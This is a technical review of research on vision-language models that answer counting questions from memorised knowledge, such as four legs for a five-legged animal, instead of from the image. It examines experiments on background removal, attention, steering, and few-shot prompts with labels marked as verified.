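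*VLMs Need Words* (2026) also finds that much of the difficulty comes after encoding, when the model has to preserve and use fine detail while generating its answer. It argues that models do best when they can match what they see to something with a name. In the picture of the five-legged puma, the model can match the animal to a name and a well-known number of legs, but it has no such match for the particular arrangement of five legs.

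### Hiding the subject and naming it

Another way to test for memory is to change how easily a model can recognise the subject without changing the parts it has to count. Vo and colleagues did this by removing the backgrounds of the VLMBias pictures. They cut the target out of the photographs with a segmentation tool, and for the flags, boards, illusions and grids they used code to remove the surroundings or make them look very different from the original. The five main models then answered the same counting questions.

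Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, and the mean bias rate fell by 40.58. The last column below shows the share of answers that were wrong in some other way.

| Model | Correct (%), before and after | Canonical or expected answer (%), before and after | Other wrong answer (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02, 40.73 | 76.79, 39.99 | 7.19, 19.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59, 42.54 | 76.63, 39.74 | 6.78, 17.72 |
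| GPT-4.1 | 13.88, 39.65 | 76.62, 32.74 | 9.50, 27.61 |
| o3 | 18.50, 35.25 | 74.81, 34.64 | 6.69, 30.11 |
| o4-mini | 20.25, 32.54 | 73.66, 28.47 | 6.09, 38.99 |
| Mean | 17.05, 38.14 | 75.70, 35.12 | 7.25, 26.74 |

This is probably the best evidence that memory plays a causal part in the large commercial models, which nobody outside the companies can probe. Without the cues that called up the usual number, the models stopped giving it, and about half of the answers that replaced it were correct. The rise in accuracy alone would be ambiguous, because removing clutter could also make the parts easier to see. But better vision should reduce mistakes of every kind, and wrong answers other than the usual number more than tripled.

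The other half were new miscounts, so the large models share the small model's weakness in counting. o4-mini gave up more canonical answers than any other model but gained the fewest correct ones. Its high bias rate on the full pictures had hidden how poorly it counted these subjects. Some of the new errors may come from the editing, since a segmentation tool can cut away part of a leg and a redrawn flag is not quite the same test.

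Alzahrani and colleagues tried a gentler version on CounterCount, keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. They point out that the counted parts often reveal the subject. A feathered wing, for example, still suggests a bird when the rest is blurred.

Adding a name, by contrast, strengthens the link to memory without changing the parts to be counted. If the errors came only from poor sight or poor counting, the name should make no difference. Yet accuracy fell by four to five points on average, whether the name appeared above the picture or in the question. With the name above the picture, accuracy fell by more than six points each for o3 and o4-mini, and by 2.67 to 3.98 points for the other three models.

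These effects look small next to those of background removal, but on most subjects the models had little room to get worse. They had more room on the chess and xiangqi pieces, where naming the game in the question raised the mean bias rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini from 69.44 to 90.97 per cent, even though the pieces on the board were the same.

### Expectations that come from the picture

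A model can also form an expectation from the image itself, and the patterned grids in VLMBias were designed to test this. Each grid is a square with 6 to 12 cells per side, and its cells contain either circles, like the faces of dice, or tally marks. Cells at the edge have one mark and the number increases towards the centre, so cells at the same distance from the edge have the same number. One cell breaks this pattern. In a tally grid, it has one mark too many or too few. In a dice grid, one of its circles is missing or replaced by another shape. The model has to give the count in that cell.

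No model can have memorised this pattern, yet 56.02 per cent of the wrong answers followed it. If these errors have the same source as the errors on animals, knowledge from training is only one of several things that can override a local detail, and a regular arrangement on the page is another.

Some of them have a simpler explanation. Neighbouring cells at the same distance from the edge share a number, so a model that looked one cell too far to the side and counted correctly would often give the expected answer. About a third of all answers for the grids were neither correct nor expected, compared with less than 4 per cent for the animals. Finding the cell and counting its contents were evidently hard in themselves, so the grids are weaker evidence about expectations than the bias rate suggests.

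### Comparing two pictures

A model that misses an extra leg might detect it if also shown an ordinary picture of the same animal. Vo and colleagues showed the five models each altered animal together with its original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always no, which the models gave 11.43 per cent of the time on average. (The paper prints 11.76 per cent, which doesn't follow from its figures for the five models.) Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answered no for 9 of the 91 pairs, GPT-4.1 and o3 for 10 each, and o4-mini for 14.

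Vo and colleagues take this as a sign of strong bias, since guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Memory could produce this result, because a model that assumes two pumas have the same number of legs has no need to compare them. But the correct answer was "no" for every pair, so a model that tends to say "yes" would do just as badly without remembering anything about pumas.

These models also struggle to compare images when they can't rely on memory. Many open models encode each picture separately, so the language model has to do any comparison, using tokens from the second picture that can attend to those from the first. In Zhang's tests, the models often failed to match exact copies of meaningless squiggles. Accuracy improved when the shapes had familiar names, but the accuracy gap between the probe and the model's answers stayed nearly the same, so a lack of names didn't explain the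 failure.

Zhang found a different failure when the task was to match corresponding parts of different objects in real photographs. The image tokens contained the match, but it didn't reach the position from which the model answers. Training only the few components that carry the comparison, 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. A model comparing a pair of pumas could fail in either way, so the side-by-side result shows that a reference picture doesn't fix the problem, but not why.

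### Attention to the right place

At each layer of a language model, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Plotting the attention weights over the patches of a picture shows where the model draws its information from. Vo and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, and found that attention in the later layers settled on the parts to be counted. For an Audi badge altered to have five rings, the token that gave the answer attended strongly to all five, but the answer was "4".

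The maps are evidence against the idea that the model attended elsewhere. However, they are selected examples, and a model can attend to five rings without counting them. In CounterCount, the counted parts also received more attention when the models answered correctly, so the amount of attention may matter as well as its location.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the pattern across a dataset in which people had marked the region of each picture that contained the answer. Early layers attended mostly to the question. Later layers concentrated on small regions of the picture and gave the marked evidence much more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered wrongly.

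They then used this attention to alter the image. For each model, they selected the 10% of layers whose attention best located the evidence in a small sample, turned that attention into a mask, and darkened everything outside it. When the models answered again from the altered images, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. Telling the models to attend to the visual evidence barely changed accuracy, with results ranging from a 0.6-point loss to a 0.8-point gain.

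This suggests that the models had located evidence they were not fully using. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is weak support for that because the mask came from the attention of another model, Qwen2.5-VL. The four models that supplied their own masks gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. All four test sets also consisted of reading tasks, such as finding a figure in a scanned receipt or document, where highlighting the right line nearly reveals the answer. If five legs were highlighted in a counting task, the model would still have to count them.

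### When the picture wins

The clearest view of how memory and image compete inside a model comes from a task in which models usually answer from the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of everyday objects, making a strawberry blue, for example, or a fly larger than a strawberry. They then asked three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, two kinds of question about the pictures. "What color is this strawberry?" should be answered from the image, and "What color are most strawberries?" from memory.

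All three models answered the first kind of question correctly more than 80 per cent of the time despite the conflict, and most of their colour errors were near misses such as gold for yellow. The second kind, about most objects of a type, caused more trouble because the models often described the altered picture instead. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on size fell from 96.64 per cent with ordinary pictures to 23.15 per cent with altered ones. These models relied too much on the image, which is the opposite of the error with the puma.

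Golovanevsky and colleagues traced the answers with early decoding, which takes the activations of an earlier layer and converts them into word probabilities using the model's final step. This shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. When LLaVA-NeXT was shown a blue strawberry and asked about most strawberries, "red" gained probability in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. The more probable colour switched at least once in 58 per cent of the colour cases for this model, but in only 25 per cent for Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent for Janus-Pro. When the question was about "this" strawberry, the colour in the image was usually more probable by the middle layers, although the probability of the remembered colour still rose slightly later.

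To control the outcome, the researchers added the average difference in activations between the two kinds of question to the model's activations at several layers. In cases a model had originally got wrong, this switched the answer from the memorised one to the one shown in the image 92.5 per cent of the time for colour and 74.6 per cent for size. Switching answers back to the memorised one worked less often, between 27.6 and 57.2 per cent of the time. Unlike a probe, this intervention changes the model's answer, so the visual answer must have been available in a form the model could use.

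These results show that vision-language models do not always favour memory over the image. The image may override memory more easily for colour because a single patch of a strawberry is enough to show that it is blue. To see that a puma has five legs, the model has to find the legs, keep them apart and combine them into a number, whereas it only has to recognise the animal to recall "four". If so, the remembered count prevails partly because the visual count is weak or incomplete. The size results also suggest this, since comparing two objects was harder to steer than reading one colour and required changes across more layers.

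## Labelled examples marked as verified

If a model gives a remembered count partly because its visual count is weak, extra evidence in the prompt might change its answer. Vo and colleagues tested this with the few-shot prompts described earlier, first with plain labels, then with labels marked as verified, and finally with a hint as well.

The tests used two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 became much more accurate, especially after the hint. o4-mini was still wrong more than 90% of the time under every prompt, and in some replies it claimed that correct labels were wrong.

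### Four prompts

Each of the four prompts added something to the one before:

- **Zero-shot:** the picture and the question, with no demonstrations.
- **Few-shot:** two demonstrations before the question, one of a mammal with four legs and one of a mammal with five. The labels read "This is a 4-legged animal" and "This is a 5-legged animal".
- **Verified labels:** the same two pictures, with "which has been verified" at the end of each label.
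- **Verified labels and hint:** the same again, with an extra line after the question, "HINT: This is an animal with an unusual number of legs."

The researchers varied the species in the demonstrations and randomised their order, so no single pair of pictures should account for the results. However, the few-shot and zero-shot prompts differed in wording as well as pictures. The few-shot prompts reproduced in the paper included instructions to answer based on the examples, then explain the answer and describe what the model had observed in the examples. The zero-shot scores are the same as in the main benchmark, where the question didn't include a request for an explanation or a description.

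The test used all 91 altered animals from VLMBias, at the usual three sizes and with both wordings of the question, giving 546 questions per prompt. The last column of the table is 100 minus the sum of the two published figures.

| Model | Prompt | Correct (%) | Canonical answer (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Zero-shot | 0.18 | 97.25 | 2.57 |
| o4-mini | Few-shot | 1.84 | 80.51 | 17.65 |
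| o4-mini | Verified labels | 2.57 | 77.94 | 19.49 |
| o4-mini | Verified labels and hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot | 9.52 | 79.67 | 10.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | Few-shot | 25.27 | 70.70 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | Verified labels | 23.81 | 72.53 | 3.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | Verified labels and hint | 60.81 | 30.40 | 8.79 |

Vo and colleagues summarise this experiment in the main text by saying that demonstrations of altered animals do not help. That is roughly true of o4-mini but wrong for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy more than doubled with two labelled pictures and rose more than sixfold with the pictures and the hint together. In the appendix, they more carefully describe GPT-4.1 as responding effectively.

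### What each addition changed

Because each prompt builds on the one before, subtracting neighbouring rows gives the effect of each addition, in percentage points.

| Addition | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: canonical | o4-mini: other wrong | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: canonical | GPT-4.1: other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled demonstrations | +1.66 | −16.74 | +15.08 | +15.75 | −8.97 | −6.78 |
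| "Which has been verified" | +0.73 | −2.57 | +1.84 | −1.46 | +1.83 | −0.37 |
| The hint | +5.73 | −64.90 | +59.17 | +37.00 | −42.13 | +5.13 |

The claim of verification did next to nothing. It came with about four more correct answers from o4-mini and eight fewer from GPT-4.1. Changes this small could easily be chance, since the models answer with some randomness and each animal accounts for six of the 546 questions. The experiment therefore gives no sign that stronger wording on a label makes either model rely on it more. (The wording named nobody who had done the verifying and no method, so it may have been a weak test of whether a well-supported label would work better.)

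The demonstrations themselves had a clear effect on both models. GPT-4.1 gave 86 more correct answers, 49 fewer canonical answers and 37 fewer other wrong answers. A good part of its gain therefore came from fewer miscounts of other kinds, which less reliance on memorised counts doesn't explain. In one such miscount, from a different test in the paper, GPT-4.1 counted four legs on a rooster that had three. The demonstrations may have made the task clearer, or may just have made "five" a more likely answer.

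o4-mini's canonical answers fell by 16.74 points, almost twice as much as GPT-4.1's, but nearly all of the answers that replaced them were wrong in some other way. Vo and colleagues describe o4-mini as strongly resistant to the examples. That is a fair description of its accuracy, but the model did change its answers. It just seldom changed them to the right number.

The hint exaggerated this pattern. o4-mini's bias rate dropped from 77.94 to 13.04 per cent, but for each correct answer it gained, it gained about ten that were neither correct nor canonical. Such answers now made up nearly four in five of its total. In the one hinted reply that the paper reproduces, o4-mini counted six legs on an animal with five. The hint evidently led it to abandon the usual number, but usually not for the right one.

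o4-mini failed surprisingly often. On mammals, a model that accepted the hint and guessed either three or five would have been right about half the time, and one that repeated "five" from the demonstration would have been right every time. Something must have steered o4-mini away from five, but the published scores don't break down its wrong answers, so it isn't clear whether it mostly overcounted or undercounted. Poor counting is a likely cause, as it was when the researchers removed the backgrounds.

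(Some replies may also be missing. The hinted percentages for o4-mini don't correspond to whole numbers out of 546. They do fit 42 correct and 66 canonical answers out of 506, which would leave about 40 replies without a usable number. The conclusion would be the same either way.)

The hint helped GPT-4.1 more than twice as much as the demonstrations did. But the researchers didn't test a fifth prompt with the hint alone, so nobody knows how much the demonstrations contributed to the final 60.81 per cent. The hint might have achieved nearly all of it by itself, or the two might have worked together, with the hint ruling out the usual number and the five-legged example suggesting which number to give instead.

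### How o4-mini disputed the labels

The paper illustrates the experiment with four of o4-mini's replies, one with plain labels, two with verified labels and one with the hint. With plain labels, o4-mini already refused to accept that the five-legged example had five legs.

In one case, the labelled examples showed a wildebeest and an antelope, and the question was about a tiger with five legs. o4-mini answered four. Its explanation cited, in the same sentence, a count of the limbs in the photograph and the fact that a tiger has four legs. It then described both example animals as having four limbs, "even though the first caption mistakenly claimed five legs". That caption was correct and included the words "which has been verified".

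The other reply was to the prompt with the warthog, the elk and the five-legged cat. o4-mini again answered four, reasoning that there were four paws on the ground. It wrote that the warthog's label correctly gave four legs, but that the elk was labelled as having five when it had only four. It concluded that "you can't trust the labels" and have to look at the image. This is sensible advice in general, but o4-mini's own count of the cat's legs was wrong.

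The paper doesn't discuss a discrepancy in this example. As printed, the prompt attaches the five-legged label to the first picture, but o4-mini attributed it to the second. The figure may show the demonstrations in a different order from the one the model received. If the figure is accurate, o4-mini mixed up the two pictures' labels. It would then have been right that the elk had four legs, but wrong about the elk's label and about both the warthog's legs and its label. That would be a failure to keep track of several pictures at once, which is a different problem from distrust and would make demonstrations less useful even if the model trusted them.

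Vo and colleagues argue that o4-mini falls back on its prior because it distrusts the labels. The replies are weak evidence for this, partly because the prompt asked for the number before the explanation. Once o4-mini had answered "four" for a five-legged tiger, it had to explain the examples in a way that fit that answer, and calling the label a mistake is an easy way to do so. o4-mini does reason before it replies, so the doubt could have come before the answer, but the paper doesn't reproduce that reasoning.

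The miscounting could also cause the distrust of the labels, in which case the distrust would explain nothing further. With no demonstrations, o4-mini gave the canonical count for 97.25 per cent of these questions. It would presumably make the same mistake about the five-legged animal in a demonstration, and so treat the label "5-legged" as false. GPT-4.1 must also have miscounted many of the demonstrations, given its own bias rate of 79.67 per cent, yet its answers moved towards the correct ones. It may have accepted the labels without checking them against the pictures.

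The paper doesn't report how often o4-mini disputed a label, beyond the word "sometimes" in the appendix heading. The researchers could have compared o4-mini's accuracy when it disputed a label with its accuracy when it didn't. If it was just as inaccurate when it accepted the labels, rejecting labels could not be the main reason for its errors. Without that comparison, the quoted replies show that o4-mini can reject a correct label, even one marked as verified, but not that this explains its score of 2.57 per cent.

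### Scores that need no counting

A model could achieve GPT-4.1's improvement without counting any legs. All 91 test animals had exactly one more leg than usual, so a hinted model could get every question right by recalling the usual number and adding one.

The next table shows what several simple rules would score on the altered animals and on ordinary pictures of the same 68 mammals and 23 birds.

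| Rule | Altered animals: correct (%) | Altered animals: canonical (%) | Ordinary animals: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs accurately | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Give the usual number | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Give the usual number plus one | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer "five" | 74.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose "four" or "five" at random | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |

With plain labels, GPT-4.1 was right 25.27 per cent of the time, less than if it had copied one of the two labels at random. With the hint it reached 60.81 per cent, still less than if it had always copied "five". It wasn't following either rule all the time, because it still gave the usual number for many questions. But if it had added one to the usual number on about 61 per cent of the hinted questions and given the usual number on another 30 per cent, its scores would look the same as if it had counted accurately on 61 per cent.

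Testing the models on ordinary pictures would distinguish these possibilities. Given a normal puma after the same demonstrations and hint, a model that counts should answer four, while a model that adds one to the usual count should answer five. Vo and colleagues report no such test; their few-shot results cover only altered animals, with or without the hint. The control would have taken little extra work, since they already had the original pictures, and would have been easy to interpret, since both models had passed the earlier check on unaltered subjects.

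One objection to this control is that the hint would be false for a normal puma, so a model that answered "five" might be deferring to the user. The result would still be informative, because the text rather than the picture would have determined the answer. A fairer version would use a warning that is true of both kinds of picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran this fairer kind of test on CounterCount. They warned models that some images were digitally altered and might therefore show unrealistic counts, and told them to count only what was visible. They gave this instruction with both original and altered images. It raised mean accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8 per cent, and had little effect on the originals. So a general warning can help slightly without making models report extra parts on ordinary subjects.

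This result is reassuring about warnings in general, but it can't replace the missing control in VLMBias. The VLMBias hint stated as fact that the animal was unusual, which rules out the canonical answer before the model processes the image. GPT-4.1 gained 37 points from that hint, compared with an average gain of 4.3 from the general warning. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the models and pictures were different, but a hint that reveals part of the answer would be expected to produce a larger gain.

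The demonstrations need the same control even without a hint. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL sixteen demonstrations, then tested it on original as well as altered animals. On the originals, counting accuracy fell by 7 points for the 32-billion-parameter version and by 6.3 points for the 235-billion-parameter version. The demonstrations had evidently made these models abandon some correct canonical answers. If GPT-4.1 became similarly prone to reporting extra legs, the change would look purely like an improvement in an experiment with only altered animals.

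It would also have helped to remove legs from some animals in the altered pictures, as Wang and colleagues did in a set whose leg counts ranged from one to five. A model that added one to the usual number would then be wrong about every animal with a missing leg.

The other is to score birds and mammals separately, which would require no new pictures. Neither demonstration showed a three-legged bird, so a model couldn't copy "three" from a label, and copying "four" or "five" would give a wrong answer. If GPT-4.1 had improved as much on birds as on mammals, copying would be a poor explanation for its gains, though the model could still have been adding one. But the published few-shot scores combine the two groups, and mammals account for 408 of the 546 questions, so GPT-4.1's 332 correct answers after the hint could all have been about mammals.

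### One reasoning model against one other

Vo and colleagues attribute the difference between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 to reasoning. They connect it with OpenAI's finding that its reasoning models hallucinate more, meaning they state false things more often. They suggest that o4-mini showed this tendency in the experiment by rejecting accurate visual information.

The experiment compared only one reasoning model with one non-reasoning model, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from their other differences. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were trained differently and are probably different sizes. Before seeing any demonstrations, GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the five main models on the animal images, while o4-mini answered only one of 546 questions correctly. Demonstrations may help a model more if it can already sometimes count the extra leg without them.

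The researchers could have tested the explanation on other models they already had. One is o3, which also reasons and scored 0.92 per cent on the animals. If o3 had followed the demonstrations, the problem would have looked specific to o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they ran without extended reasoning, would have been even more useful because it gave the canonical answer to every animal question. If Claude had also ignored the demonstrations, a strong prior would have explained o4-mini's result at least as well as reasoning does.

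The hinted scores are also hard to square with a general tendency to reject information. After the hint, o4-mini gave the canonical answer 13.04 per cent of the time, compared with 30.40 per cent for GPT-4.1, so by that measure the reasoning model was more responsive to the prompt. "Rejects accurate information" describes some of its replies, in which it disputed labels on other animals, but it mostly accepted a statement about the animal it was asked about and then gave the wrong number.

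A better way to test the explanation is to give the same demonstrations to closely matched models with and without reasoning. Wang and colleagues did this with the standard and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL and with Gemma-4, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They tested a small and a large model from each family. The Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL did about as well as the standard ones at both sizes. Reasoning improved the smaller Gemma-4 model and made no consistent difference to the larger one. Reasoning did not appear to make demonstrations less effective in any of the four comparisons.

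This counts against the explanation by Vo and colleagues but doesn't refute it. The scores combine five tasks, including naming colours and judging which way an object faces, so gains elsewhere could hide a loss on leg counting. The researchers also limited the reasoning runs to 1,024 tokens and marked any output without an answer in curly brackets as wrong. This could have penalised models that reasoned at length, but that would make reasoning look worse than it is, so it can't explain why they found no harm. They also didn't examine whether any model disputed its labels, so reasoning models may still do so more often than others.

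So far, the evidence shows resistance to labels only in o4-mini under these prompts, so it would be premature to extend the finding to reasoning models as a class. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the weak results to the use of too few demonstrations, with only two examples and two different labels between them.

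## What a label on another animal can tell a model

Before asking whether more demonstrations would help, it is worth working out how much two of them should have helped. The label on a five-legged elk is only indirect evidence about a cat, but a labelled demonstration could still convey four things:

- what an answer looks like, such as a single number
- that animals with an unusual number of legs exist
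- how common such animals are in this set of pictures
- that the task is to count the legs in the picture, not to give the usual number for the species

A labelled example could teach the model little about the answer format, because the question already asked for a number in curly brackets. Showing that exceptions exist also adds little. If a model estimates that 1 in 10,000 animals has five legs, that estimate already allows for such animals, and one more case somewhere in the world barely changes it.

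How common exceptions are in this set matters much more, because it changes what to expect of the next picture. How the question is meant also matters much more. The label "5-legged" on an elk rules out the pedantic reading that the question is about the species, because elk as a species have four legs. The label "4-legged" on an ordinary warthog fits both readings, so it doesn't show which one is meant.

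Wang and colleagues ran controls that roughly separate these functions. They gave Qwen3-VL 32B sixteen demonstrations of various kinds, then asked it to count animals' legs.

| What the demonstrations showed | Leg-counting accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 32.1 |
| Animals, labelled with leg counts | 54.4 |
| Plain shapes, labelled with counts | 43.5 |
| Blank images, labelled with leg counts | 28.4 |
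| Animals, labelled with colours | 34.6 |
| Plain shapes, labelled with colours | 20.2 |
| Traffic signs, labelled with shapes | 25.2 |

Accuracy fell slightly with the blank images, which kept the answer format and the range of possible answers. The colour demonstrations added only 2.5 points, even though they included animals in colours their species never has and so showed that this set contained strange animals. Counting plain shapes produced about half of the full gain. Shapes have no usual count, so these examples gave no information about how common odd animals are, but they did show that the task was to count. The other half may come from learning how common the exceptions are, or from demonstrations that look more like the test pictures. These results cover one model and pool original and altered animals, so a loss on the original animals could hide part of a gain on the altered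 ones.

### How the base rate changes the answer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For two possible counts, it says

odds of five after looking = odds of five before looking × strength of the image,

where the strength of the image is how many times more likely that visual evidence would be if the animal had five legs than if it had four.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 animal in 10,000 has five legs and that the image favours five over four by 50 to 1. The odds of five legs after seeing the image are 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so the best guess is still "four". Now suppose the image and the model's ability to read it stay the same, but the context shows that 1 animal in 10 in this set has five legs. The odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 per cent, and the best answer is "five".

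The next table varies the strength of the image as well.

| Strength of the image | Chance of five legs if exceptions are 1 in 10,000 (%) | Chance of five legs if exceptions are 1 in 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.02 | 18 |
| 50 to 1 | 0.5 | 85 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 50 | 99.9 |

It isn't obvious what base rate a model should take from the prompts that Vo and colleagues used. One of the two labelled animals had five legs, which would suggest a rate near one half if the pair were a random sample. But the researchers chose one of each on purpose, and a model might reasonably suspect as much. (Every animal in the test had an extra leg, so the demonstrations understated the true rate.)

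### The label as testimony

So far the model has treated the label as true. A more cautious model would treat it as a claim about the image it came with, and weigh it against what that image shows and what is normally true of the animal.

Keep the invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 and an image that favours five by 50 to 1, and suppose that 1 label in 100 is wrong, with four and five the only possible counts. The label "5-legged" is then 99 times as likely on a five-legged animal as on a four-legged one. The odds that the labelled animal has five legs are

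1/9,999 × 50 × 99 ≈ 0.5,

which is a probability of about 33 per cent. A model in this position should think it twice as likely that the label is wrong. If only 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the last factor becomes 999 and the probability rises to about 83 per cent.

Multiplying the factors assumes that, for a given true number of legs, errors in the label are independent of errors in the model's reading of the image. But a tail that looks like a leg could mislead both the model and the person writing the label. The two pieces of evidence would then partly overlap, and 33 per cent would be too high.

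The words "which has been verified" imply a lower error rate. A model that treated them as meaning 1 error in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 should go from rating the fifth leg as unlikely to rating it as likely. Yet the wording made almost no difference to either o4-mini or GPT-4.1.

One possible reason is that neither model gave an unsupported claim of verification any credit. Another is that the calculation above holds the base rate fixed, when a strange label is itself a reason to suspect a strange set of pictures. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that somebody has assembled a set in which 1 animal in 10 has five legs, and otherwise assumes 1 in 10,000. One labelled example then has these effects, if every image again favours five by 50 to 1:

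| Share of labels that are wrong | Chance that the labelled animal has five legs (%) | Chance that the next animal has five legs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | – | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 33 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 84 | 81 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 83 |

A single example can greatly change a model's answer about the next animal, even when the label is only moderately reliable. Making a fairly reliable label ten times more reliable adds just two more points. Verification should therefore matter most to a model that starts out doubtful, and add little for one that already trusted the plain label. Such trust may explain GPT-4.1's results, but it explains o4-mini's poorly, because o4-mini kept disputing some labels after the researchers had called them verified.

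A model can coherently dispute a correct label. If o4-mini's reading of the elk favoured five legs only weakly, or favoured four, then doubting the label was a sensible conclusion from bad evidence, and the fault would lie in how little weight the image carried. A clear picture of five separate legs should favour five by far more than 50 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, the picture and a label with a 1 per cent error rate would together give a 99 per cent probability of five legs, even with the base rate fixed at 1 in 10,000. On this account, stronger wording on the label would not correct the model's weak reading of the image.

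### Labels against prior knowledge in text

Researchers first studied labels that compete with prior knowledge in text-only models. A typical prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one. The model can already recognise a favourable review, so it is unclear what the labels add.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the task's inputs with text from an unrelated source lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points in several of the models, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly.

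Min and colleagues therefore separated the pairing of inputs with labels from the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, and found that the pairing mattered least. This finding shouldn't carry over to the elk. Their models had mostly learned the right rule already, so correct pairings added little, whereas "5-legged" is informative about the set only because it belongs to a particular picture. If this explanation is right, we would expect the blank-image result above.

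Random labels give a model no consistent rule to follow. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) supplied one by flipping the labels, so that every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50 per cent. With 16 demonstrations of each class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, which means it mostly followed the flipped labels rather than what it had learned about the words in training. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and smaller models hardly changed their answers.

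Training mattered as well as size. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent with flipped labels, but the versions with instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell below chance. The instruction-tuned models were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so they could learn from demonstrations, but they were less likely to do so when the labels contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. Symbol tuning, which trains models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels, reversed this effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels much more often than chance on some datasets, although their training had included no flipped labels.

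Small models still struggle with this. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched inverted labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 per cent on another, about what tossing a coin would achieve. (The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero. That figure is empty, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite.)

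These experiments show that labels can override a prior, but their task differs from the leg-counting test. Flipped labels are false, and a model that follows them adopts a rule that determines every later answer. The labels on the warthog and the elk were true, and there is no rule for working out a cat's leg count from an elk's. The text models also saw 32 demonstrations for a choice between two answers, while the animal prompts had only two demonstrations.

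### What labelled images have taught models

Early tests of demonstrations with images mostly used captioning or question answering, and the gains came largely from learning the expected answer format. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) tested six models with increasing numbers of examples from three standard test sets. Accuracy rose slightly under the usual scoring, but the improvement almost vanished when another language model judged the answers by their meaning instead of their exact form. In one set, for example, a model that replied "I don't know" got no credit until it learned to write "Unanswerable".

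Zong and colleagues responded by assembling ten tasks in which the examples contain information the model needs. In one, each example pairs a scene of simple objects with an attribute, such as the colour red, and a number. The prompt doesn't mention counting, so the model has to infer from the examples that it should count. When a question is about how many legs an animal has, the model already knows it should give a number of legs, so the examples add less information.

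In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also distinguish tasks that are clear without examples from those that aren't, and concentrate on the clear ones. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. For the reasoning models, each demonstration also included a written explanation. They conclude that current models can barely learn from demonstrations.

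Their scores are more mixed than that. On three sets of reasoning questions, the best few-shot score was higher than the zero-shot score in only 15 of 42 comparisons, even though taking the best of four prompt lengths favours few-shot prompting. On OK-VQA, a set of common-sense questions about pictures, it was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons, and Llama-3.2-11B's score rose from 20.05 to 44.03 per cent. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. OK-VQA compares each answer with a list of reference answers, so learning the expected style helps, whereas a language model judged the answers to the reasoning questions.

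The quality of the explanations made little difference. When Huang and colleagues based the explanations on correct reasoning supplied with the datasets, the scores of the two models they tested rose or fell by less than two points. This is evidence that models take little from a demonstration on a task they already understand. But these test sets were not designed to contradict the models' expectations, so the models often had no strong wrong expectation for an example to correct.

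*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) tests models on a task they can't solve reliably without examples, posed both in words and in pictures. Each problem describes or shows a group of coloured shapes. One item stands out by shape and another by colour, and only the examples show which kind of difference the model should report.

| Model | Text: accuracy with no examples, with four (%) | Images: accuracy with no examples, with four (%) |
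|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.80, 88.40 | 45.20, 63.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.00, 80.47 | 43.60, 76.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.40, 91.40 | 44.60, 72.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.00, 89.67 | 48.00, 78.80 |

Four labelled pictures raised every model's accuracy by between 18 and 33 points. Wang and Li describe performance as degrading with image demonstrations, but it does so only in comparison with text demonstrations, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained slightly more from pictures than from text. Most scores without examples were close to half, so the models could probably see the odd items and were guessing which one to name.

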